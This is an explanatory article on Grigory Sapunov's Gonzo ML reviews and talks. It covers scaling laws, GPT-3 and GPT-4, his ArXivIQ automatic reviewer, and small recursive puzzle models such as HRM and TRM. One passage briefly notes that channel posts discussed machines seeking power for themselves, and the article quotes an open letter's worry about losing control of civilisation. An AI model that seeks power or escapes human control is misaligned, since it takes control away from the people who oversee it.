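# Grigory Sapunov's reviews of research on scaling, language models and general intelligence

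## Who Grigory Sapunov is and how the reviews are written

Grigory Sapunov is a software engineer and the co-founder and chief technology officer of Intento, a translation-technology company. Sapunov also reviews machine-learning research papers under the name Gonzo ML, in a Russian-language Telegram channel and an English newsletter. Many of the papers concern large language models, the kind of software behind ChatGPT. A recurring question in the reviews is whether making these models bigger keeps making them better, and whether that leads to anything like general intelligence.

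Reviews mix reporting with opinion, so a reader who wants to know what Sapunov thinks has to separate the two. This is harder with some of the reviews he has published since mid-2025, because software wrote them.

### Career

Sapunov used to head development of Yandex.News, the Russian search company's news service, according to Heisenbug's *Grigory Sapunov*, a 2020 conference biography. Sapunov took up deep learning (machine learning with many-layered neural networks) in 2011, a year before image-recognition results won over much of the field. Early projects included RoadAR, which recognised objects on the road, and Icon8, which applied neural-network filters to pictures.

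Intento followed in 2016. According to The Org's *Grigory Sapunov*, it began by benchmarking "cognitive services" (ready-made AI functions that companies rent out online) and giving customers one programming interface to all of them. Sapunov also taught courses on deep learning and big data in those years.

Sapunov also holds a PhD in artificial intelligence and the title of Google Developer Expert, which Google gives to outside specialists. Manning lists both on *Grigory Sapunov*, its author page for his book *Deep Learning with JAX* (September 2024). JAX is a Python library from Google for numerical computing. It can derive from a mathematical function a second function that computes gradients, which indicate how to adjust a network to reduce its error. It can also compile the code and spread the work over many chips. In the book's welcome note, Sapunov described JAX as already the main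 framework at companies such as DeepMind.

So Sapunov reads papers as an engineer who has compared other people's models for a living and knows how training code works. Nothing in these biographies suggests experience of training the very largest models. The book and the title also tie Sapunov loosely to Google, whose papers Sapunov reviews. These ties don't seem to have made the reviews very deferential. In July 2025 Sapunov covered DolphinGemma, Google's model of dolphin sounds, in Gonzo ML under the subtitle "We'd like to know more..."

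### Some vocabulary

A *language model* is a neural network trained to predict how a text continues. Given the start of a passage, it computes a probability for each possible next piece; the program picks one, adds it to the passage and repeats. Surprisingly, this simple procedure produces systems that can solve word problems, and researchers still dispute why. Some think the model only rearranges sentences from its training text, while others think it has built a sophisticated model of the world.

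The pieces, called *tokens*, are words or parts of words. A common English word is usually one token, but a rare one is split into several. Engineers also count tokens to measure how much text a model has learned from.

*Parameters* are the adjustable numbers inside the network. Training changes them slightly, again and again, to reduce the prediction error. A model's size is usually measured by its number of parameters. Large language models have billions, whereas the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, a puzzle-solving network discussed later, has 27 million.

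A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare systems. ARC-AGI, which matters a good deal in Sapunov's later reviews, is a family of puzzle tests in which a system must infer a rule from a few examples and apply it to a new case. A score depends on preparation as well as ability. A small network trained on one kind of puzzle may outscore a general-purpose language model on it and still be unable to do anything else.

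An *agent* is a language model that runs in a loop with tools. The model writes an action, such as a search or code to run, and the surrounding program carries it out and returns the result. The model then writes the next action. People also use the word more loosely for a language model with one assigned role in a larger system. Sapunov's automatic reviewer consists of agents in at least this looser sense.

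*AGI*, or artificial general intelligence, means a system with roughly the full range of human cognitive abilities. Some definitions require human-level performance at most paid work, while others require the ability to learn an unfamiliar task quickly. A system could nearly meet one of these standards and still fall far short of the other.

### The newsletter, the channel and the talks

The best-documented facts about Sapunov concern his newsletter, *Gonzo ML*. According to its entry in Reletter, a directory of newsletters, it was about four years old and had reached 122 issues by late November 2026, with Sapunov as its only listed author. The newsletter's archive also points to a single author, as all twelve posts from 27 May to 19 October 2025 carry his name. Most discuss a single paper, though one is about books on neutrinos.

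Reletter classes the newsletter as weekly, but Sapunov posted little or nothing there for about six months of 2026. Sapunov returned in the autumn with *Nobody here writes code by hand any more*, which opens by attributing the gap to how much life had changed over the previous six to twelve months, mostly because of AI. If the newsletter doesn't mention a development from the middle of 2026, readers therefore can't infer what Sapunov thought of it.

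The Telegram channel's starting date, readership and full list of contributors are unconfirmed. The newsletter's age doesn't show when the channel began. The newsletter has a single author, but the channel may have a co-author, so a channel post can safely be credited to Sapunov only if he signed it or the same text appears in the newsletter. Reletter shows the newsletter's subscriber numbers only to paying customers, and claims about Gonzo ML's influence would need such a figure to support them.

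Sapunov also gave two conference talks, in 2021 and 2023, which are valuable because they predate the automatic reviewer and show what Sapunov chose to tell an audience at the time. In 2026, Sapunov gave a Russian-language podcast interview to Ivar Maksutov of the science site PostNauka about how agents are affecting software engineering. Talks and interviews are good evidence of Sapunov's general outlook, but they are less reliable on the details of a particular paper, which a speaker may simplify or recall from memory.

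The list of newsletters that Sapunov recommends on Gonzo ML is weaker evidence. It includes Jan Leike's on AI alignment, Jack Clark's *Import AI* and one by François Chollet, who created ARC-AGI. The list gives some idea of what Sapunov reads, but it doesn't show that he agrees with any of the writers.

### "The ArXiv Problem" and the automatic reviewer

Sapunov's essay *The ArXiv Problem*, subtitled "And My Attempt at a Solution", appeared in the newsletter on 19 June 2025. ArXiv is the online repository where researchers post papers, often before any journal has reviewed them. The attempted solution is almost certainly ArXivIQ, a second newsletter Sapunov had launched seventeen days earlier.

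In the launch post, Sapunov (2025) called the stream of machine-learning papers "impossible to follow alone". He was complaining about the time it takes to read them, while other people have worried more about where the papers come from. 404 Media reported that arXiv later restricted review articles and opinion pieces in computer science because language models had added to a flood of submissions. Paul Ginsparg, who founded arXiv, told Data & Society that the repository's rejections had spiked since 2023, when ChatGPT and similar tools came into wide use.

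Sapunov proposed ArXivIQ in response to the faults he saw in existing digests. Automatic digests save time, but they tend to be too general and can miss nuance or hallucinate. Manual ones can't keep up with daily uploads. He gave "my own GonzoML" as an example of the "fully manual" kind, which is the best evidence that GonzoML's reviews up to that date were written by hand. He planned ArXivIQ as a combination of the two, in which a person would choose the papers and software would write about them.

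Sapunov chooses papers from a running shortlist that he compiles from conference trackers, feeds, colleagues' suggestions and browsing. A paper can qualify for a new method, a surprising negative result, a milestone benchmark or simply "good authors". He also looks for signs of rigour, such as published code, acceptance by peer reviewers or ablation studies, in which researchers remove one component of a system at a time to see which matter. The plan was to cover one paper each weekday.

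The chosen paper then goes to a system Sapunov named the Multi-Agent Review Engine. An analytic agent extracts the interesting information. A skeptic agent looks for methodological faults, such as a missing baseline (a simpler system that the new one should beat) or p-hacking (trying analyses until one looks significant). A synthesizer agent turns the material into a structured outline of methods, results and limitations. Other agents sometimes contribute. Sapunov keeps a full log of the process and spot-checks the output before publishing because hallucinations "are still a thing", although Sapunov also claimed that the more critical agents had helped to mostly solve them. The launch post contains no error rate or comparison with human reviews that readers could use to test that claim.

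An ArXivIQ post is thus decent evidence that Sapunov found a paper interesting. It is poor evidence that he believed the paper, since a famous author list can be enough for him to choose it. It is no evidence that he shares the post's criticisms, because an agent instructed to look for faults will tend to report some. Spot-checking catches false statements, but it doesn't show that he agrees with the software's opinions.

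Near the end of the same description, Sapunov writes that he "may also add my own remarks and thoughts", so a post might contain more human work than its label suggests. This makes it harder to tell where the machine stops and the expert begins, which readers want to know, according to the launch post. The word "I" in an automatic review doesn't show that Sapunov wrote the passage, because language models also write in the first person.

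It is even harder to tell how Sapunov's threads on X are written. The launch post covers ArXivIQ and mentions Gonzo ML, but not X. A thread might be handwritten, a shortened automatic review, or a mix of the two. It is safest to treat a thread as a sign that Sapunov thought a paper worth sharing, and to attribute its opinions to Sapunov only where a signed, handwritten text makes the same point.

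### Two reviews of one paper

On 12 October 2025, Sapunov opened Gonzo ML's *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* by regretting not having got around to a "manual breakdown" of that summer's paper when it was new, "though I did do an automatic one". The paper seemed important enough to go back to, partly because a newer model had drawn on it.

Sapunov evidently found the automatic review inadequate, and published a second review of the paper in October. Only the October review is a safe guide to Sapunov's opinion. Someone who quoted the first, which Sapunov also published, might credit Sapunov with an objection that the skeptic agent produced. They would also date Sapunov's considered view of the model earlier than Sapunov is known to have written one.

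The "fully manual" description of June 2025 and the "manual breakdown" of October don't cover posts from 2026. By then Sapunov had changed his working habits considerably, at least for code, so each later newsletter needs checking.

### Telling Sapunov's judgment from the paper's

Even a handwritten review is mostly summary. A statement in one counts as Sapunov's own judgment if it is a first-person remark, a comparison not made in the paper, or a criticism not conceded there. The October review has examples of all three, along with a few statements that are easy to misattribute.

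The first-person remarks are the easiest to spot. "Cool work, in short" is a verdict, and in a sense so is "Maybe I didn't fully understand the idea", which Sapunov wrote about a training step that the paper's authors justify by analogy with brain rhythms. Elsewhere Sapunov admitted not understanding how the authors built one of the networks they used for comparison. These admissions show where Sapunov's opinion of the paper carries less weight.

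It takes more checking to tell whether a comparison is Sapunov's own or comes from the paper. One part of the training reminded Sapunov of AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, which also feeds its output back in for another round of refinement. A long passage then traces the model back to networks that Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in the early 1990s, and Sapunov describes the whole approach as "good old ideas well forgotten". But Sapunov also notes that the paper itself cites one of the model's predecessors, a 2014 design called Clockwork RNN, so that link is not Sapunov's discovery. The opinion that the field had neglected the idea for decades probably is Sapunov's own, but confirming that would require reading the paper alongside the review.

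The criticisms in a review can come from the paper's authors, from other researchers or from Sapunov himself. Sapunov is reporting when he repeats the authors' admission that their method of computing gradients is an approximation. He is also reporting when he says that the organisers of the ARC competition ran their own tests and concluded that the hierarchical design, the paper's central idea, made little difference to the score, though a reader could mistake this for his own objection. Sapunov himself doubted the organisers' conclusion. He asked why, if the design hardly matters, the plain network of similar size in the paper scored only about half as well.

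The same care applies to the talks. A claim quoted from a paper on a slide counts as Sapunov's own only if Sapunov adopts it, either aloud or in unquoted text on the slide.

Some sentences are hard to classify under this rule. The October review describes how the trained network came to resemble the brain in one respect. Sapunov introduces this, without using "I", as "perhaps the deepest finding" and as validation of the paper's design, and later reports the paper's caveat that the evidence on this point is still only correlational. The enthusiasm may be Sapunov's, or it may closely paraphrase the paper. When the wording leaves this unclear, the sentence can't count as Sapunov's opinion.

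## From GPT-3 to GPT-4, 2020 to 2024

Sapunov's two conference talks reviewed the state of natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computing that deals with human language. He gave *NLP in 2020* on 4 February 2021 and *NLP in 2023* (Sapunov, 2023) at DataFest Yerevan on 9 September 2023. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the two talks, in November 2022, so comparing them gives a rough test of whether ChatGPT made Sapunov more excited or more worried about language models.

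Slides are weak evidence because they leave out what the speaker said aloud. A slide with only a paper's title shows little more than that Sapunov thought the paper worth mentioning. The short unquoted comments between the slides are more useful.

### GPT-3 as a "new way of learning"

In the first talk, Sapunov presented GPT-3, OpenAI's large model of 2020, as a "new way of learning". Previously, engineers used fine-tuning, in which they took a network already trained on a lot of general text and trained it further on one task, changing its parameters. According to OpenAI's *Language models are few-shot learners* (2020), this took thousands or tens of thousands of examples per task. With GPT-3, a user could instead put the task in the prompt, leaving the parameters unchanged. For example, if the user types three English words with their French equivalents and then a fourth English word, the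 most likely continuation is its French translation. Researchers call this in-context learning, or few-shot learning when the prompt contains a few examples.

Like Sapunov, Dario Amodei called few-shot learning a "new capability". In a press statement for OpenAI, he said it had emerged from a model ten times larger than any before it. The paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, reports strong results on translation and question answering, along with some datasets where the method still struggled.

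"Learning" may not be the right word for what GPT-3 does with the examples in a prompt. The model keeps nothing from them once the prompt is gone, and it may only be recognising a kind of task that appeared many times in its training data. If so, GPT-3 offered a much easier way to elicit a skill that came from ordinary training. An engineer who just needs a translation can ignore the difference, but it matters a lot to anyone who wants to know whether such a model could handle something really new.

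### The scaling law

The first talk also had slides on scaling laws. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, trained language models of many sizes and fitted a curve to their errors. They found that, as long as neither training data nor computation is the limit,

L(N) = (N_c / N)^0.076

N is the number of parameters, excluding those that only encode the vocabulary, and N_c is a constant of about 8.8 × 10^13. L is the loss, the usual measure of prediction error. It is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over a long text. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero.

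GPT-2, from 2019, had 1.5 billion parameters and GPT-3 had 175 billion, roughly a hundred times as many. According to the formula, a hundredfold increase multiplies the loss by 100^-0.076, or about 0.70, whatever the value of the constant. With the constant included, the predicted loss falls from about 2.3 to about 1.6. This corresponds to a rise from about 10% to about 20% in the typical probability (the geometric mean) that the model assigns to the correct next token.

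That is a large gain, but the exponent is small. Doubling the number of parameters lowers the loss by only about 5%, and halving the loss requires a model about nine thousand times larger. The same curve can therefore support optimism, because the loss keeps falling, or pessimism, because each further step requires a much larger increase in model size.

The formula also can't predict the size at which a model starts to translate or do arithmetic, because it gives only the average error on text. The scaling law and the "new way of learning" are therefore separate claims. They are linked by the observation that few-shot performance improved greatly as models grew. That finding comes from the particular models OpenAI trained, and no formula as neat as Kaplan's describes it.

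Kaplan's team had advised using most of any extra computation to make models larger. With ten times the computation, a model should be about 5.5 times larger but train on only 1.8 times as much text. DeepMind (2022) tested this balance again with more than 400 models and concluded that the large language models of the day were far too big for the computation used to train them. It recommended increasing size and data at the same rate, so that ten times the computation would go to a model about 3.2 times larger, trained on about 3.2 times as much text. Training computation is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens, so a model a quarter of the size can train on four times the text with the same computation. DeepMind estimated that this would have been a better use of the computation that went into Gopher, its own 280-billion-parameter model. It then trained Chinchilla this way, with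 70 billion parameters.

GPT-3 was trained on about 300 billion tokens, fewer than two per parameter, whereas Chinchilla had about twenty per parameter. GPT-3 was short of data by that standard, so the factor of 0.70 above is best read as what size alone could have achieved with plenty of text. In an October 2022 lecture at Princeton, *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Maskara and Park (2022) presented Kaplan's result as the "initial" scaling law and DeepMind's as the "modified" one. Sapunov's slides of February 2021 came more than a year before DeepMind's correction, so they could not have included it.

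### The problems Sapunov listed in 2021

The first talk covered what GPT-3 could do and included a section on the problems of large models. That section dealt mainly with the cost of training, carbon emissions, the extraction of training data and the "Stochastic Parrots" critique.

The small exponent leads more or less directly to high costs and emissions, because each further improvement needs several times the computation and electricity, which fewer organisations can pay for. Extraction is a privacy problem because an attacker can have a model generate a great deal of text and pick out the passages it has memorised word for word, which can include names and phone numbers.

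The phrase "stochastic parrots" comes from a paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues, presented at a conference the month after the talk. They argued that a language model combines words according to how often they occur together, with no access to what they mean, and that the human reader supplies the meaning. They also argued that huge, unfiltered collections of text pass on the prejudices they contain. If Bender and colleagues are right about meaning, a "new way of learning" overstates what GPT-3 does. Sapunov gave his audience both views. He may not have agreed with the critique, but he was presenting objections to large models, some of them fundamental, well before ChatGPT.

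### What had changed by 2023

The first numbered topic in Sapunov's second talk is "Prompt Engineering is a job". The new way of learning had become an occupation in two and a half years, and Sapunov showed a job description for it. He also remarked that prompting resembles "good-old (another) NLP". This is presumably a joke about neuro-linguistic programming, a self-help method with a poor scientific reputation whose practitioners claim to change people by choosing the right words. Prompting in 2023 also involved a good deal of folklore about which words work.

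In the abstract of its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI had announced that GPT-4 passed a simulated bar exam with a score around the top 10% of test takers. In the talk's most interesting comment on intelligence, Sapunov said that "we" now test language models on human exams instead of special machine-learning datasets, and added in brackets that "a lot of anthropomorphizing" was going on. He exaggerated the change in testing, since OpenAI also reported scores on ordinary machine-learning benchmarks. His worry about anthropomorphizing is fair, though he didn't explain it on the slide. A person who passes a bar exam can usually do many other things that the exam doesn't test. Nobody had shown that this is also true of a language model, which may have seen very similar questions in training. OpenAI acknowledged in the same abstract that GPT-4 was less capable than humans in many real-world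 scenarios.

This sceptical remark, in Sapunov's own words, is the closest thing in the slides to a verdict on whether GPT-4 was approaching human intelligence.

Sapunov gave GPT-4 a single slide of figures, with the warning "Unknown characteristics, only rumors". According to these rumours, GPT-4 had about 1.8 trillion parameters and used about 280 billion of them at each step. It was reportedly a mixture of experts, in which a small routing network sends each token through only a few of the model's sub-networks. Sapunov also repeated rumours of about 13 trillion training tokens and a cost of $20 million to $60 million. For Google's PaLM 2, the rumoured figures were 340 billion parameters and 3.6 trillion tokens.

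If the figures are roughly right, they fit DeepMind's correction fairly well. PaLM 2 would be smaller than the first PaLM, which had 540 billion parameters, and would have been trained on about ten tokens per parameter. GPT-4 would have had about seven, or 46 if one counts only the parameters in use at each step. But these ratios are based on rumours, and Kaplan's formula wouldn't give a trustworthy prediction for a mixture of experts even with confirmed figures, because it describes models that use all their parameters at every step. The slide is better evidence that OpenAI and Google had stopped publishing such figures for their best models by 2023. Sapunov could use published numbers to discuss scaling in 2021, but two years later an outside reviewer had to rely on leaks.

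Sapunov still compared models by the computation behind them where he could. He rated the model from the start-up Inflection AI as worse than GPT-4 and PaLM 2, but noted that "it's in a different compute class". He also listed more than a dozen open models, which anyone could download, from Meta's LLaMA (7 to 65 billion parameters) to Falcon, whose largest version had 180 billion. He wrote that there was "still a gap" between commercial and open-source models, but did not say on the slide how large it was. The word "still" suggests that he expected the gap to narrow, though one word is weak evidence of that.

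### Translation

Sapunov made his firmest claims about translation, which is Intento's business. He wrote in his slides that language models were already disrupting machine translation and might soon replace some translation systems. He also wrote that "Transcreation replaces Translation". Transcreation is a marketing term for rewriting a text so that it works for a new audience, which language models can do on request, unlike conventional translation systems.

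*Google Pathways Language Model*, an article in the trade publication Slator, gave decent evidence for the disruption. It reported that PaLM had matched specialised translation systems on language pairs that included English, even though Google had not deliberately given it the parallel data (texts paired with their translations) that those systems learn from. About 78% of PaLM's training data was in English. Its results were weaker on pairs without English, which left a good part of the world's translation work to the specialised systems for the time being.

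Sapunov still saw a use for the older translation systems. Language models solved tasks better in English than in languages with less training text, so translating a question into English first might improve the answer. It might also be cheaper, because users pay by the token and the same text may take more tokens in Korean than in English. Language models could in turn clean up a text before translation, or correct the grammar, tone and terminology afterwards. The idea that the two "may still need each other" was convenient for a company that sells access to translation systems, but the reasons given for it are specific enough to check.

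Sapunov also discussed scaling in this part of the talk, quoting researchers on the "curse of multilinguality". As a model of fixed size learns more languages, those with little text at first benefit from related languages, but past some point overall performance gets worse because the languages compete for the same parameters. The researchers found that a larger model eases the problem. This is a more concrete argument for size than the general curve, since it includes a reason the extra parameters help.

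One of Sapunov's slides is titled "Prompting MT (our prediction in 2021)", where MT stands for machine translation. By his account, he and his colleagues predicted translation by prompt more than a year before ChatGPT. People tend to remember the predictions that came true, but this one is consistent with the first talk, where prompting was already the main novelty.

### Agents and models that see

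Sapunov discussed models that handle images or sound as well as text under the heading "Multimodality is a norm". This was truer of research than of products. He noted that GPT-4 had learned from both text and images, but developers using OpenAI's API couldn't yet send it a picture. The same part of the talk has a slide that reads "DeepMind Gato 2 is on the horizon?" and shows the original Gato paper. Gato, from 2022, was a single network that could play video games, caption images and control a robot arm, and some people saw it as a step toward AGI. The slide shows that Sapunov was watching for a successor, but not how much he expected of it.

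Auto-GPT was an experimental agent that took a goal in ordinary language and had GPT-4 break it into sub-tasks, with tools such as web search and file storage. Sapunov noted that it had 148,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub, about twice as many as PyTorch, a software library that much of the field depends on. Stars are bookmarks, so the count measured curiosity about the program. Sapunov gave no figure for how often Auto-GPT reached its goal, and wrote only that it "will attempt" to.

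In his slides, Sapunov compared Auto-GPT with a more cautious design, language-model programs, without choosing between them. In a language-model program, a programmer writes an ordinary algorithm that calls the model at certain steps. The algorithm keeps track of progress, and the model gets only the instructions and text it needs for the current step. Auto-GPT leaves the planning to the model, so one bad early decision can spoil everything after it. In a language-model program, a person fixes the plan in advance, which makes errors easier to find but limits the program to tasks that someone has already worked out how to do.

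### Four open letters

The last numbered topic of the 2023 talk is "Safety, Legal & Ethical issues". It covers misuse, then legal questions such as who owns a model's output and what happens if the model generates libel. Sapunov then describes a push towards transparency and responsibility, adds "But different approaches", and quotes four open letters.

"Pause Giant AI Experiments" called on all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It asked, among other things, whether people should risk losing control of civilisation. The second letter, "Time is running out", called for ethical guidelines, binding national and international regulation, and more safety research. The part Sapunov quoted did not call for a pause. The third letter came from LAION, a German non-profit that assembles open training data, and had the slogan "keep up the progress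 tempo". LAION wanted an international, publicly funded supercomputer with 100,000 AI chips for training open models, arguing that outsiders can find a model's risks only if they can examine it. In the fourth letter, consciousness researchers called for mathematical and experimental tools to determine whether an AI system is or could become conscious.

The first and third letters conflict. If the danger lies in the abilities of the next model, a public machine for building large models and giving them away makes it worse. A pause does little if the danger is that a few companies control models nobody else can inspect, since the same companies would still hold the strongest models when it ended. The other two letters are compatible with either position.

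The alarming lines in this part of the talk are all quotations, and Sapunov didn't say on the slides which letter he would sign.

### The missing reviews, and the channel in May 2023

Reviews Sapunov wrote himself would be much better evidence than slides, but his GPT-3 review for Intento's blog is inaccessible. So are any reviews he wrote of Chinchilla, PaLM, GPT-4, or the main models of 2024, such as Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. He may well have covered them, but the accessible list of posts in Gonzo ML's archive goes back only to May 2025, which leaves out the newsletter's first years. There is no basis for attributing to him any view of the 2024 models.

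The available Telegram channel posts from early May 2023, beginning with *Some interesting educational materials*, are unsigned, so Sapunov may not have written them. Several are about Geoffrey Hinton, the neural-network pioneer who had just left Google to warn about AI, and include long quotations from him. In one, on few-shot learning, Hinton claimed that people lose their apparent advantage in learning speed when they are compared with a language model that has already had its general training. Others are about machines that seek more power for themselves. The poster added almost no commentary to the Hinton material. A post on IBM's plan to pause hiring for jobs AI could do included a remark, in Russian, about the contours of the future that had arrived.

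In the same few days the channel ran a detailed review of Unlimiformer, a method from Carnegie Mellon University for giving a model very long texts. A standard model compares every token with every other, so doubling the text quadruples the work. Unlimiformer cuts the text into overlapping chunks and converts each into vectors (lists of numbers). It puts only the vectors from the middle half of each chunk, where every token has context on both sides, in a searchable store. At each step of writing, the model looks up only the most relevant vectors. An earlier method needed a separate store for each part of the model that does the looking up. The Carnegie Mellon team rearranged the formula for comparing tokens so that all these parts could share one store, with no new parameters to train. Unlimiformer improved summaries of long documents.

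The reviewer liked the method, called it cheap and cheerful, and noted that it adds computation when the model runs. The reviewer added that earlier attempts at the same problem, several of which the channel had covered, had never caught on. Two months after GPT-4 came out, the reviewer was still judging papers by how their methods worked and how much computation they needed.

### Did ChatGPT change Sapunov's tone?

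The first talk dealt with how GPT-3 learns and how error falls as models get larger. The second was mostly about the industry, including jobs, search engines, coding tools and rival companies, and the text of its slides doesn't mention the scaling laws of Kaplan or DeepMind. Developments in the field explain much of this change. ChatGPT didn't exist in early 2021, and GPT-4 couldn't be plotted on a scaling curve in 2023 because its size hadn't been published.

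Sapunov also sounds more confident in 2023, but about adoption. He writes that prompt engineering "is a job" and multimodality "is a norm". The remarks closer to intelligence are a complaint about anthropomorphizing and a question about Gato, and the term AGI doesn't appear in the slides' text. If anything, "a new way of learning" is a bolder claim about what models are than any of the unquoted comments from 2023.

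Both talks have a section on risk. The concerns in 2021 were mostly about how companies build large models: the cost of training, its emissions and whose data is used. By 2023 they were more about what people do with the models and whether anyone can control them. The pause letter and the replies to it appeared that spring, so a survey of the year could hardly have omitted them, and Sapunov reported the argument without taking a side. He had also reported the parrots critique in 2021, when it was just as current. On this evidence, ChatGPT changed what Sapunov had to cover much more than it changed his attitude, though a shift he expressed only aloud or in his reviews from those years could easily be absent from two sets of slides.

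## Small models and alternatives to scaling, 2025 to 2026

Several papers that Sapunov covered in 2025 and 2026 propose changing how a model computes instead of making it larger. Nearly all large language models are transformers, which pass information through a stack of layers. In October 2025 Sapunov wrote in Gonzo ML that transformers are "generally quite shallow with fixed depth" and therefore struggle with problems that need deep, step-by-step reasoning.

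Each layer of a transformer does many operations at once, but the layers run in order, so their number limits how many steps can build on one another in a single pass. Sapunov placed transformers in the complexity classes AC⁰ or TC⁰, which cover problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve, whatever the problem's size. A recurrent network can feed its state back into itself as many times as necessary. Sapunov noted that such networks are generally Turing complete, meaning that in principle they can compute anything a computer can.

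But the limit applies only to a single pass. A language model that writes out its reasoning makes a new pass for every token and can read what it wrote before, so it gets as many steps as it has room to write. The argument is a reason to expect standard models to be wasteful on long chains of reasoning, but not to expect them to fail.

### The Hierarchical Reasoning Model

Sapunov's main example was the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), from the Singapore company Sapient Intelligence. Its 27 million parameters are divided between a fast low-level module and a slow high-level one. The fast module updates its state several times while the slow module's state stays fixed, and gradually settles on a provisional result. The slow module then uses that result to update once. This changes the fast module's problem, so it starts settling again. With N rounds of T fast steps, the network makes N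 × T updates in sequence, even if it has few layers.

Sapunov compared the slow module to a project manager who assigns a worker one corner of a sudoku, waits for the result and then assigns the next. Recurrent networks tend to settle too early, after which further steps change almost nothing, and this arrangement is meant to prevent that.

An outer loop runs both modules in repeated bursts of computation. After each burst, the network produces a complete answer and scores for stopping and continuing. If it continues, the next burst starts from the state the last one reached. During training, the network receives a correction after every burst. Sapunov called the stop-or-continue mechanism, adaptive computation time, "my favorite topic". It lets users allow more bursts on hard puzzles without retraining the network.

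HRM scored 40.3% on ARC-AGI-1, against 34.5% for OpenAI's o3-mini-high and 21.2% for Anthropic's Claude 3.7. On the harder ARC-AGI-2, it scored 5%, against 3% for o3-mini-high. It also solved 55% of a set of very hard sudokus and 74.5% of a set of large mazes. Language models that reasoned in words solved none of the puzzles in either set.

Sapunov found these results impressive for such a small model. He also reported an experiment with 3.8 million sudokus that bears more directly on scaling. Making a plain transformer deeper helped, up to a plateau, but making it wider didn't, while HRM solved nearly all the puzzles. Sapunov remarked that the graph had only three points for HRM. Sudoku is also an unusually pure test of sequential search, but the experiment does show that where extra parameters go can matter more than how many there are.

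The comparison with o3-mini-high is much less informative, because HRM was trained on each kind of puzzle, while o3-mini-high received them only in a prompt. For ARC-AGI, the figure of about 1,000 training examples counts only the 960 original tasks. Sapient also created up to 1,000 altered versions of each task by rotating, flipping or recolouring the grids.

### What the ARC Prize check found

ARC Prize, which runs the ARC competition, tested HRM on hidden tasks for its August 2025 analysis, *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*. HRM scored 32% on 100 ARC-AGI-1 tasks, nine points below its published result. A drop of this size is at the high end of normal variation, but a model that had only overfitted the public tasks might have dropped to 10% or less. On 120 ARC-AGI-2 tasks HRM scored 2%, which ARC Prize did not consider meaningful progress.

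ARC Prize then ran ablations to find which parts of the system produced the score. It replaced the two modules with an ordinary transformer of the same size and kept everything else. The transformer came within about five points of HRM without any tuning, and HRM's small advantage may have come from its extra computation.

The outer loop mattered far more. Going from one burst to two raised the score by 13 points, and going from one to eight doubled it. Most of the benefit came from using extra bursts during training rather than when answering. A model trained with up to 16 bursts but limited to one when answering scored more than 15 points higher than a model trained with one. Training the network to improve its own drafts seems to have made its first drafts better.

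The check also showed how specialised HRM is. When it answers, the model receives the input grid and an identification number but not the task's worked examples, so it must have learned during training which rule goes with that number. To run HRM on hidden tasks, ARC Prize had to train it on those tasks' worked examples first. The answers to the test grids stay hidden, so this isn't cheating, but HRM can't attempt a puzzle that was absent from its training.

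ARC Prize concluded that HRM gained little from practice on other tasks and that most of its performance came from memorising solutions to the specific test tasks, but its own results are less clear-cut. Training HRM without the 560 tasks from outside the evaluation set lowered its score from 41% to 31%, a drop of about a quarter. ARC Prize guessed that training on one task at a time would lower the score to about 21%. If so, about half of HRM's score depended on learning from several tasks together.

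Sapunov's review covers the check in a section on the hidden-task scores and the ablations. He drew the natural conclusion jokingly, asking whether the Universal Transformer or ALBERT, two older designs that reuse the same layers, is "our everything". But he was puzzled that the plain transformer in Sapient's paper had scored only 21% if the hierarchy hardly mattered. The outer loop may well explain the low score. ARC Prize's transformer had the loop, and if Sapient's made its prediction in a single pass, it should have scored about half as much as HRM, which it did.

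Sapunov did not mention the identification numbers, which are the strongest reason not to treat HRM's score as a sign of general reasoning. He ended his history of hierarchical recurrent networks with "Perhaps the time for these architectures has finally come." The check supports that hope somewhat for recurrence, but very little for the hierarchy.

### The Tiny Recursive Model

A week later, on 19 October, Sapunov published a review of *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025), which replaced HRM's hierarchy of two modules with a single two-layer network of 7 million parameters, the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM). TRM scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2, better than HRM and most of the language models of the time.

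In the basic procedure, the network takes a rough solution, computes a better one, and repeats the process on the result. According to *Small Models Solve Hard Puzzles*, a network that does only this doesn't keep track of the changes it has made. TRM therefore carries forward both its current answer and a separate set of vectors that serve as working notes. It updates the notes several times, then uses them to revise the answer.

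TRM is also trained differently from HRM, which computes gradients from only the last step of each module, on the assumption that the earlier steps have already settled. Jolicoeur-Martineau dropped that assumption and computed gradients through a whole round of updates. This takes more memory, but it is practical for a two-layer network, and it accounted for much of the improvement. Adding layers made the network generalise worse, presumably because it had so few training examples.

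The text of Sapunov's TRM review is inaccessible, so his verdict is unknown, though he had called the paper "buzzworthy" a week earlier. TRM's results support ARC Prize's reading of HRM, since TRM did better than HRM with one network and no brain-inspired hierarchy.

Later work on TRM has had mixed results. *Depth vs Recursion*, by Miasoedov, Brayko and Lukmanov, compared it with a standard transformer on jigsaw puzzles. The two did about equally well on grids up to three by three, but on larger ones the transformer's accuracy collapsed while TRM's held up. *Tiny Autoregressive Recursive Models* adapted the design to next-token prediction. In small tests with equal computation, the full design brought no reliable gain, although some simpler models that refine their output in two stages did well. This result matters more than the jigsaw comparison for anyone hoping that TRM will lead to a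 better language model.

### Do deeper models use their layers?

A few months earlier, on 27 May 2025, Gonzo ML published Sapunov's review of research on depth in large language models, "Are Deeper LLMs Smarter, or Just Longer?" The subject and date suggest that he was reviewing *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025). Sapunov's review is also inaccessible, and his answer can't be inferred from its title.

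*Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* studies three families of open models, Llama 3.1, Qwen 3 and OLMo 2. Each layer in these models adds its output to the residual stream, a running total of vectors that carries information from one layer to the next. The paper reports that layers in the second half add much less than those in the first half, with a sharp change between the two, and that skipping a layer in the second half does much less damage.

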